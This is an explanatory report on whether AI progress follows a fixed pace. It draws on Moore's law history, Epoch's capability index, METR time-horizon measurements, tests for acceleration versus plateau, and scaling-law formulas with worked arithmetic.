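# Is the Pace of AI Progress Fixed? What Sets It and What Could Change It

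## What it would mean for AI progress to follow a law

Several measures of AI systems' abilities have risen along smooth curves, which engineers, investors and journalists often call laws, after Moore's law in the chip industry. Read literally, the word implies a fixed pace that nobody sets or can change. The pace may instead result from how much companies spend, how many people work on the problem, how long each new system takes to build, and what governments allow.

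If the pace of AI progress is constant, anyone can extend a chart of past results to predict when a given ability will arrive. If the pace depends on spending and effort, that prediction holds only as long as both keep growing as they did in the years on the chart. Some leaders of AI laboratories expect systems that do most economically valuable work at human level or better within one to four years. On that schedule, governments would have to prepare much faster or events would overtake them, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). (Language models drafted most of that text, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, directed and checked it.) The same study recommends forecasts that show how the dates change under different investments and policies, which makes sense only if the pace can change.

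In this report, an AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that an automated process adjusts during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Post-training then shapes it for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring rule. It is saturated when the best models come so close to the top score that their scores no longer show which is better. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

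The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double. A quantity that starts at Q₀ with doubling time T reaches Q₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. In a decade, it grows 32-fold if the doubling time is two years and about 1,000-fold if it is one year, so mistaking one doubling time for the other makes a ten-year forecast wrong by a factor of about 32.

### Four meanings of "law"

A physical law holds whatever people do. Neither spending nor regulation can change the speed of light, for example. An empirical regularity is weaker, because it is a pattern that has held in the data so far but that no known mechanism guarantees. The scaling laws of AI are empirical regularities. They are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. Two of the people with the most to gain if these patterns continue have also described them as regularities.

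In late 2024, when commentators were asking whether scaling had hit a wall, the chief executives of Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic both said that scaling laws are only empirical. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told a company conference that "these are not physical laws". Nadella (2024), in *Ignite Keynote*, called them "just empirical observations" that hold as Moore's law did for a long time, and he welcomed the doubters because doubt would push engineers towards new model designs, data and computer systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, "They're not laws of the universe. They're empirical regularities." He would bet on them continuing but was not certain they would. He guessed that language may contain a long, smooth tail of ever rarer patterns, and that a larger network may capture more of the tail, so that performance improves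 smoothly with size. He labelled this pure speculation, and in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast he had called the success of scaling "almost entirely an empirical fact". Both companies depend on investors who believe in scaling, which makes their chief executives more credible on this point than a critic would be.

An industry can also adopt a trend as a target, in which case the curve is smooth partly because people work to keep it going. This has begun to happen in AI. The Indian Express describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for higher scores on a chart from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. The chart plots the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in hopes of continuing its upward line. This competition still falls well short of the shared schedule that chip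 makers eventually drew up.

The most ambitious use of the word "law" is to claim that progress is historically necessary. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, made the best-known claim of this kind in his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns". He argued that engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, so the rate of improvement itself rises. He granted that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually stops improving, but said that another then takes over. His main evidence was the growth in computing power that a fixed sum of money would buy across the twentieth century, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last part of that period. He also argued that a technology attracts more resources as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up its progress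 further.

Kurzweil therefore had a causal account, and the exhaustion of one kind of chip would not refute it. It is a claim of necessity because it asserts that a successor will always appear and that the resources will always follow. The long series of past successors is evidence for this, but it is the same kind of inductive evidence that Amodei and Nadella have for scaling. The claim is also hard to disprove, because the curve may switch to a new technology whenever the old one fails.

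### Inputs and calendar time

The term "scaling" is often used for two different predictions. One is that capability rises predictably as models get larger and are trained with more compute and data. The other is that capability rises predictably over time. In his keynote, Nadella introduced "scaling laws" and, within a few sentences, illustrated them with a doubling in performance "every six months or so". But a scaling law relates a model's capability to its inputs, not to the date, so it would still be true if nobody trained another model for ten years.

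A simplified case shows how a relation between inputs and capability can produce a steady trend over time. Suppose every tenfold increase in inputs X adds b points to a capability score S, so that S = a + b·log₁₀(X), and developers multiply their inputs by ten every k years. The score then rises by b/k points a year, which plots as a straight line over time. The value of b depends on the technology, while k depends on budgets, factories and power supplies. If k goes from two years to four, progress slows to half its pace even though the relation between inputs and capability hasn't changed. The line also isn't enough to work out b and k separately, because it would look the same if each tenfold increase added fewer and fewer points while developers scaled up proportionally faster.

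Amodei's own forecast in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview ties progress to calendar dates. He said models had gone from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate and then towards that of a PhD in successive years, and that eyeballing this rate gives human-level ability "by 2026 or 2027". He called the method totally unscientific and thought a mild delay was more likely than arrival on time. He said progress could be derailed if developers ran out of data or couldn't enlarge their computing clusters as much as they wanted, or if a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips. All three would be failures of supply, and none would show that scaling laws had been wrong. Earlier in the conversation he compared network size, training time and data to three reagents in a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of them runs out. He also allowed that scaling itself could fail,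 with larger models no longer getting better for reasons nobody understands, but he had seen no evidence of that.

In a later essay, Amodei wrote of a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities behind the swings in public mood. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, objected that this redefines scaling laws, much as people have redefined Moore's law so that it still holds. The comparison is apt, because Moore's law has changed meaning over time and its inputs are well recorded.

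### Moore's law as the precedent

Gordon Moore directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published his observation about the cost of chip components in April 1965. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon over more of them, but it also raises the odds that a flaw will ruin the chip, so at any given time a certain number of components per chip makes each one cheapest. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50, found that it had been doubling roughly every year, and extrapolated to 65,000 components by 1975. He was confident about the rate in the short term and thought it "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term, though he saw no reason for it to change much in ten years.

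The forecast proved quite accurate, and in 1975 Moore changed the law. He told a conference of engineers that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by 1980. According to *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006), he expected a new, very dense kind of memory chip to use up the gains available from clever circuit design by about 1980, after which growth would slow. The new memory failed because background radiation disturbed it, and growth slowed almost immediately to the rate he had predicted, several years early.

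Other versions followed. For the memory chips that became the industry's yardstick, Mollick measured a doubling in density about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Popular accounts switched from the number of components to performance and settled on 18 months, the version Nadella gave his audience. Moore had also left 1965 to 1968 blank on his 1975 chart because no product from those years came near the limit of what factories could make. His partner Robert Noyce reprinted the chart in two widely read magazines without that qualification. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws, each replacing the last in time to keep the whole looking accurate.

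People still forget this. The Indian Express describes a doubling "roughly every year" that held up for more than 50 years. Doubling every year for 50 years would multiply a number by about a million billion, while doubling every two years would multiply it by about 33 million.

From the late 1970s the curve did hold fairly steady, and by then the industry had reasons to keep it that way. Chip makers plan years ahead, and each new generation of chips needs new materials and manufacturing equipment, mostly from other companies, to be ready at the same time. When suppliers all expect the same date, they can invest to meet it. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, credits Moore and his closest associates with promoting the law throughout the industry for this purpose, and with establishing national and later international technology roadmaps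 that set the direction and pace of innovation. It describes the law as a tool Moore designed partly to sell chips and outcompete rivals.

Moore remembered less planning. He told an interviewer, whom Mollick quotes, that when he made his 1975 forecast he did not think "anybody was planning their business around it". Companies probably began to do so later, and competition was a large part of the reason. Mollick considers the entry of foreign producers into the memory market critical, since the goods there were interchangeable and firms competed mainly on price. Carver Mead, the physicist who presented Moore's plots to universities, companies and the military, said the law is "really about people's belief in the future" and their willingness to work for it. Moore agreed, in remarks that Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reprints, that such a thing becomes "more or less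 a self-fulfilling prophecy" once established.

Progress in chips took research, and *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much. It starts from an accounting identity in which a technology's growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth that each researcher brings about. It treats growth in chips as constant since 1971, at the 35% a year (continuously compounded) implied by a doubling every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, it adds up the research spending of about 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divides the total by the wage of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, rather than a count of those actually employed.

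That number rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or about 6.8% a year. The industry therefore had to double its research effort every ten years to keep the same pace. By the same arithmetic, a research effort the size of 1971's, at 2014's productivity, would double chip density about every 36 years.

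The factor of 18 depends on which spending is counted across the industry, and under other rules Bloom and colleagues get factors from 8 to 26. An undercount of research in the early years would exaggerate the rise, so they included firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. They also assume constant growth, which would understate the fall in productivity if Moore's law has slowed. The 36-year figure needs more caution. They suspect that productivity in chips fell so fast partly because effort rose so fast, and a smaller workforce would have used up the easy ideas more slowly.

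Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, disputes its framing. By its count, chips had become some 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first did. It is hardly surprising that this takes more people. Why should exponential growth be the default? This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it when they write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. The complaint doesn't challenge the paper's measurement. If anything, it strengthens the case against treating steady exponential growth as natural for a technology, since people have to keep increasing their effort to sustain it.

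A chart of transistor counts doesn't show the eighteen-fold increase in research effort. It shows a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) from 1971 onwards, and a reader who took that line for a law of nature would have had no reason to ask about research budgets. Kurzweil could answer that growing budgets are part of his law, since success attracts money. In chips it did for four decades, because customers kept buying and firms kept reinvesting, but either group could have stopped.

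Inputs to AI have been growing much faster than inputs to chips did. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in late 2024 that most frontier developers were working at a scale of roughly $1 billion. He expected a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, and said developers had ambitions to build $100 billion clusters in 2027. That would be a hundredfold increase in three years, whereas the chip industry's research effort took more than four decades to grow eighteen-fold. The comparison is inexact, because the AI figures for later years were plans, and they measure the cost of computing clusters rather than research budgets. A forecast that extends the capability curve by date assumes that someone will keep paying for increases of this kind.

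## How the pace is measured and whether it has been constant

Most of the evidence about the pace of AI progress comes from two charts. One shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, publishes it. The other is METR's plot of software task lengths. On both charts, the best models of the past two years lie close to a straight line, but the vertical axes measure different things, and the slope of each line depends on the year it starts.

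### An index made from many benchmarks

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend, so Epoch AI combines nearly 40 of them into one scale, as its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. It estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, rating a model as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks and a benchmark as harder if capable models do badly on it. The index can therefore compare two models even if nobody tested them on the same benchmark. Epoch uses at least four benchmark scores for each model, according to its *Epoch impact report 2025*.

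Epoch AI also converts the index back into expected benchmark scores, using a logistic (S-shaped) curve for each benchmark. Such a curve has the form

p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the expected score, θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. Suppose ten points take a model from 50% to 90% on some benchmark, so that its odds rise from 1 to 9. Ten more points raise the odds to 81, a score of just under 99%. The index rises by ten points in both steps, but the benchmark score rises by 40 percentage points in the first and about 9 in the second.

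Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model with 160 points isn't twice as capable as one with 80. A straight line on this chart means the top score rises by the same number of points each year.

The trend line steepens in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the gain at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and describes the data from before 2023 as very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the increase in the yearly gain at 90%. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2025) gives a December 2025 estimate of 15.5 points a year for the faster period, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18.

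The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. The record was 142.7 in December 2024 (the full o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 162.5 in June 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5). The rise from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 works out at about 15 points a year, so the faster pace continued into 2026.

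### The length of tasks

METR starts from a collection of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable human time, it relies on estimates. AI agents then attempt every task several times, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

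p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and p is the model's chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which p is 50%. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1 and a sixteenth when β = 0.5.

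A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, as one of the measure's creators explains in a note for METR (2026). Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length and doesn't apply to each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of somebody new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and an employee who knew the code would often be quicker.

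METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same height, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last column shows the yearly growth calculated from them.

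| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

(METR did not re-test models from before 2023, so the first row combines old estimates for those with new ones for the rest.)

Measured growth is faster when the series starts later. It also depends on the tasks used, and the new collection shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

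*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, describes the recent trend as a doubling every three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. METR's doubling time of 88.6 days is only two or three weeks shorter but gives 17-fold growth a year.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had penalized large values of β, which made the fitted curves too shallow and pushed the 50% horizon up for the strongest models and down for the weakest. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The January doubling times predate the correction, so they probably overstate growth a little. But a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, and the January fit implies about eight doublings over 2024 and 2025, so the correction can't explain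 much of the speed-up.

### Where METR's tasks run out

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for it runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model passes and some that it fails, but it has few left that the best models fail. None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks in the January collection that take eight hours or more. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

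A shortage of tasks affected earlier results too. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original collection, although frontier models moved through that range in 2025.

METR's own checks on the Opus 4.6 figure give quite different answers. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowers it to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model did so well on a few published machine-learning research tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks.) In another check, METR replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its performance was now strictly better. This happens because occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

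The task lengths are uncertain as well. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of the researchers' estimates lie within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction for this lowers frontier horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged collection "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but timing one programmer on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Lee also doubts that METR could find many experienced people willing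 to leave their jobs for weeks to do one.

Saturation looks like a slowdown on an ordinary benchmark, but on METR's chart it widens the error bars. The newest points are therefore compatible with either acceleration or a return to the older, slower trend.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

Fitting a line to each half of a chart nearly always gives two different slopes, so a difference alone is weak evidence that the pace changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applies a harder test by checking which curves would have predicted later results. It uses four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two that Epoch built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

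Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a third was a line with at most one bend, placed by a statistical procedure. The other five steepened continuously, from a mild logarithmic acceleration through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

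Epoch fitted each curve to only the data up to a cut-off date and compared its predictions with later results, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the test. The main score was the typical error (the root mean square) over the six months after each cut-off, a period Epoch chose beforehand. To check the ranking, Epoch prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three large developers. It also left out observations in turn to see whether another curve would score best.

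Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration when compared with a single line through the data since 2023. The pair of lines predicted best across these three, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving about two to three times as fast as other models. On individual measures, several continuously steepening curves also predicted well, so the test can't determine the growth rate or whether the pace changed once or is still rising.

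Results on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted them best. This may be because developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with much confidence.

This exception matters for judging how widely the acceleration applies. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. That makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and reports similar exponential trends with horizons of very different lengths. However, much of that data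 is less reliable, and exponential growth in a field does not show that the growth sped up in 2024.

The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that came within a few months of one another. Developers began using more computation when a model answers and relied more on reinforcement learning in post-training. Epoch's test dates the change in pace but can't show how much each of these contributed. Epoch also chose the split between the two kinds of model after seeing how well reasoning models did, so the test isn't quite a blind forecast.

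### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fit an S-shaped curve to 15 record-setting models, the last of them OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth in minutes slows, falls on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve in its original paper, but placed the inflection point far in the future.

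Much of the difference probably comes from the units. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fit this curve by minimising the squared error in minutes. GPT-2, the oldest model on the chart, had a horizon of about two seconds, so an error there hardly counts, and the 2025 models largely determine the curve's shape.

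Their second model gives a reason why growth could look exponential for years and then stop. It divides ability into what a model can do without reasoning and what reasoning adds:

h = γ₁ · B(d) · (1 + γ₂ · R(d)).

B is base ability and R is reasoning ability. Each follows its own S-curve in the release date d, and R counts only when a model has reasoning switched on. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of the two contributions. Because the parts multiply, fast growth in reasoning can make up for base ability levelling off. Ge and colleagues prove that in a simplified version, where several evenly spaced S-curves multiply together, the product grows exponentially until the first inflection, then at a declining rate until the last, and then flattens. Fitting the curves to METR's data puts the inflection for base ability on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Progress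 would then level off unless a breakthrough as large as reasoning followed.

They offer this as a plausible alternative and don't claim to have shown that a plateau is coming. They acknowledge that they judged their curves on the data they fitted them to, and that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's.

Later measurements count heavily against the single S-curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. METR's time-horizon estimates on either side of the supposed inflection in June 2025 were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, so the curve implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. METR puts Opus 4.6, released eight months later, at 12 hours. The switch to new tasks accounts for some of the gap, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 also extends down to five hours,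 so that model alone could just fit under a ceiling adjusted for the new tasks. But the estimate for Mythos Preview, 16 hours or more, is hard to reconcile with even the adjusted ceiling.

The two-part model is harder to test against METR's chart. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, but by then the tasks are too short to show the difference. Its claim that base ability was already past its inflection in late 2024 can be checked against other evidence. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out its reasoning, which is close to what B is meant to capture. The 50% horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Ability without written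 reasoning was evidently still rising fast, though the size of the jump is uncertain because Astra comes close to saturating these tasks too.

### Why a short record fits many curves

METR objects to fitting S-curves at this stage. The left side of a logistic curve is almost exponential, because e^x/(1 + e^x) nearly equals e^x when x is well below zero. If the data cover only that side, small changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously.

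Claims that growth is accelerating have a similar weakness. Suppose the horizon's growth rate rises steadily, by one doubling per year each year. Over a two-year record, a straight line between the end points on METR's logarithmic chart differs from this curve by at most half a doubling. METR's confidence intervals often extend a whole doubling in each direction, so with a dozen models the bend is easy to miss. If the line and the curve are extended, they differ by four doublings (a factor of 16) two years after the record ends, and by 12 doublings (a factor of about 4,000) after four years. A record twice as long would show a bend four times as large.

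*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, shows the same thing with real results. It applies item response theory to METR's individual tasks and tries four trends in ability, one linear, two accelerating and one levelling off. All four fit the past about equally well. On the levelling trend, models almost never reach tasks that take a human a month, while on the other three they eventually do. Some of the noise arises because tasks that take people equally long can differ several-fold in difficulty for an AI.

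A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably count against some of these curves. With the older models added, the four trends still fitted about equally well. The post did not test a line with a break at the arrival of reasoning models, although by eye such a line seemed to fit METR's longer record better than a plain one. A line with that break is close to the pair of lines that did best in Epoch's test. The evidence that the pace rose in 2024 is therefore fairly good, but the evidence about the shape of the curve since then is weak.

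### Start dates and units

The average yearly rise in the ECI record depends heavily on the starting point. The record rose by an average of 11 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The average is 16 if measured from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and 13 if measured from o1 in December 2024. The February 2024 figure is higher than the first because the record had barely moved in the year before, from 126.2 to 126.5. A trend drawn at that point would have shown a standstill just before the fastest gains in the series. The standstill may be partly an artefact, since GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130.

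The measured pace also depends on the required success rate. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success, but on the trend or slightly below it at 80%. Some of that gap may come from METR's choice of a logistic curve, since METR found that reasonable alternatives lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure a horizon at 99%.

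On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, by Todd's count. Outside estimates on Epoch's scale put the model on trend. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's scores, so the two results did not come from independent tests. Anthropic's chart compares the model only with earlier Anthropic models, whereas Epoch's scale allows comparison with models from every developer. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, and catching up with rivals can look like an acceleration on a chart of one company's models.

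The choice of units can determine whether a curve flattens. A model that improves from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% accuracy gains 9 percentage points and then less than one, but each time it makes a tenth as many errors. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that many measures with a maximum are closely related to measures without one. In their simplified account, benchmark accuracy levels off as training compute grows, while the logarithm of the inverse error rate, in effect the number of nines in the accuracy, keeps rising almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. They imagine two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, so her measure can't go above 100% and later models make less and less difference to her. The other wants to hand over the longest task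 the agent can do with tolerable errors, and task length has no upper limit.

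## What scaling laws fix and what they leave open

Scaling laws are the strongest candidates for a law of AI progress. They relate performance to inputs such as training compute, rather than to dates. Some have held across a 100-million-fold range of training compute, whereas the trends on the Epoch and METR charts are based on a few years of results.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%. Most scaling laws predict the loss.

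### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei was among them. When neither data nor compute held a model back, its loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L = (N_c/N)^0.076.

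N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The team found similar power laws for data and compute, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. The network's ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with little effect on the loss.

The formulas also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many training tokens. Developers built larger and larger models and kept training them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. To test this, they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher,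 an earlier model four times its size, and did better on a large range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each training step may change the network. The 2020 team had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Most of the 2020 models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's. The 2020 results fit a clean power law, but following them led the industry to divide compute wrongly between model size and data for two years.

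The 2022 formula has separate terms for size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data and training steps. A and B set how large these penalties are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

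Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and got different constants.

| Constant | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |

The original fitting program stopped too early, as the 2022 team later confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate. The early stop also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The uncorrected formula put the optimal ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The corrected formula puts it at about 20, which agrees with the two other methods in the 2022 paper. The estimate of B is still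 imprecise, with a standard error of about 1,300.

### One formula at different speeds

The part of the loss that training can remove is L − E, the reducible loss. Training compute is roughly C = 6ND. If developers choose N and D to minimise the loss for a given C, then N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the formula makes both penalties shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β).

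With the 2022 exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, γ is about 0.154. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, because 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70. The corrected exponents give a cut of 34%.

How long it takes to reach ten times the compute depends on how fast compute grows. If developers use five times as much each year, it takes 1.4 years. If they only double it each year, it takes 3.3 years. The scaling-law formula has no variable for time, so it is consistent with either pace.

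The growth rate of compute also matters more than the disputed exponents do. Halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute on the 2022 exponents and 49 times on the corrected ones. If compute grows fivefold a year, those increases take 2.8 and 2.4 years respectively. If it only doubles each year, both take 2.3 times as long.

A steady pace requires compute to keep multiplying. If developers added one unit of compute to their largest training run each year, they would need nine years to go from one unit to ten. They would then need another 90 years to reach 100 units and cut the loss by the same percentage again.

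### Effective compute

Better methods can lower the loss without more compute, as Chinchilla did. On the corrected formula, a model with the best split between size and data would have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. Researchers count such a gain as if it were extra compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress:

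C_eff = C × S.

S is efficiency relative to a chosen starting year. If C grows by a factor of g_C in a year and S by a factor of g_S, effective compute grows by a factor of g_C × g_S.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split the growth of compute further. They estimated that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The product is 11.25, which they rounded down to ten because every factor is uncertain. They also cited a sixfold estimate for algorithms, which would double the product. At 11.25-fold growth, effective compute rises tenfold in about 11 months. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, the yearly factor would fall to 4.5 and a tenfold rise would take 18 months.

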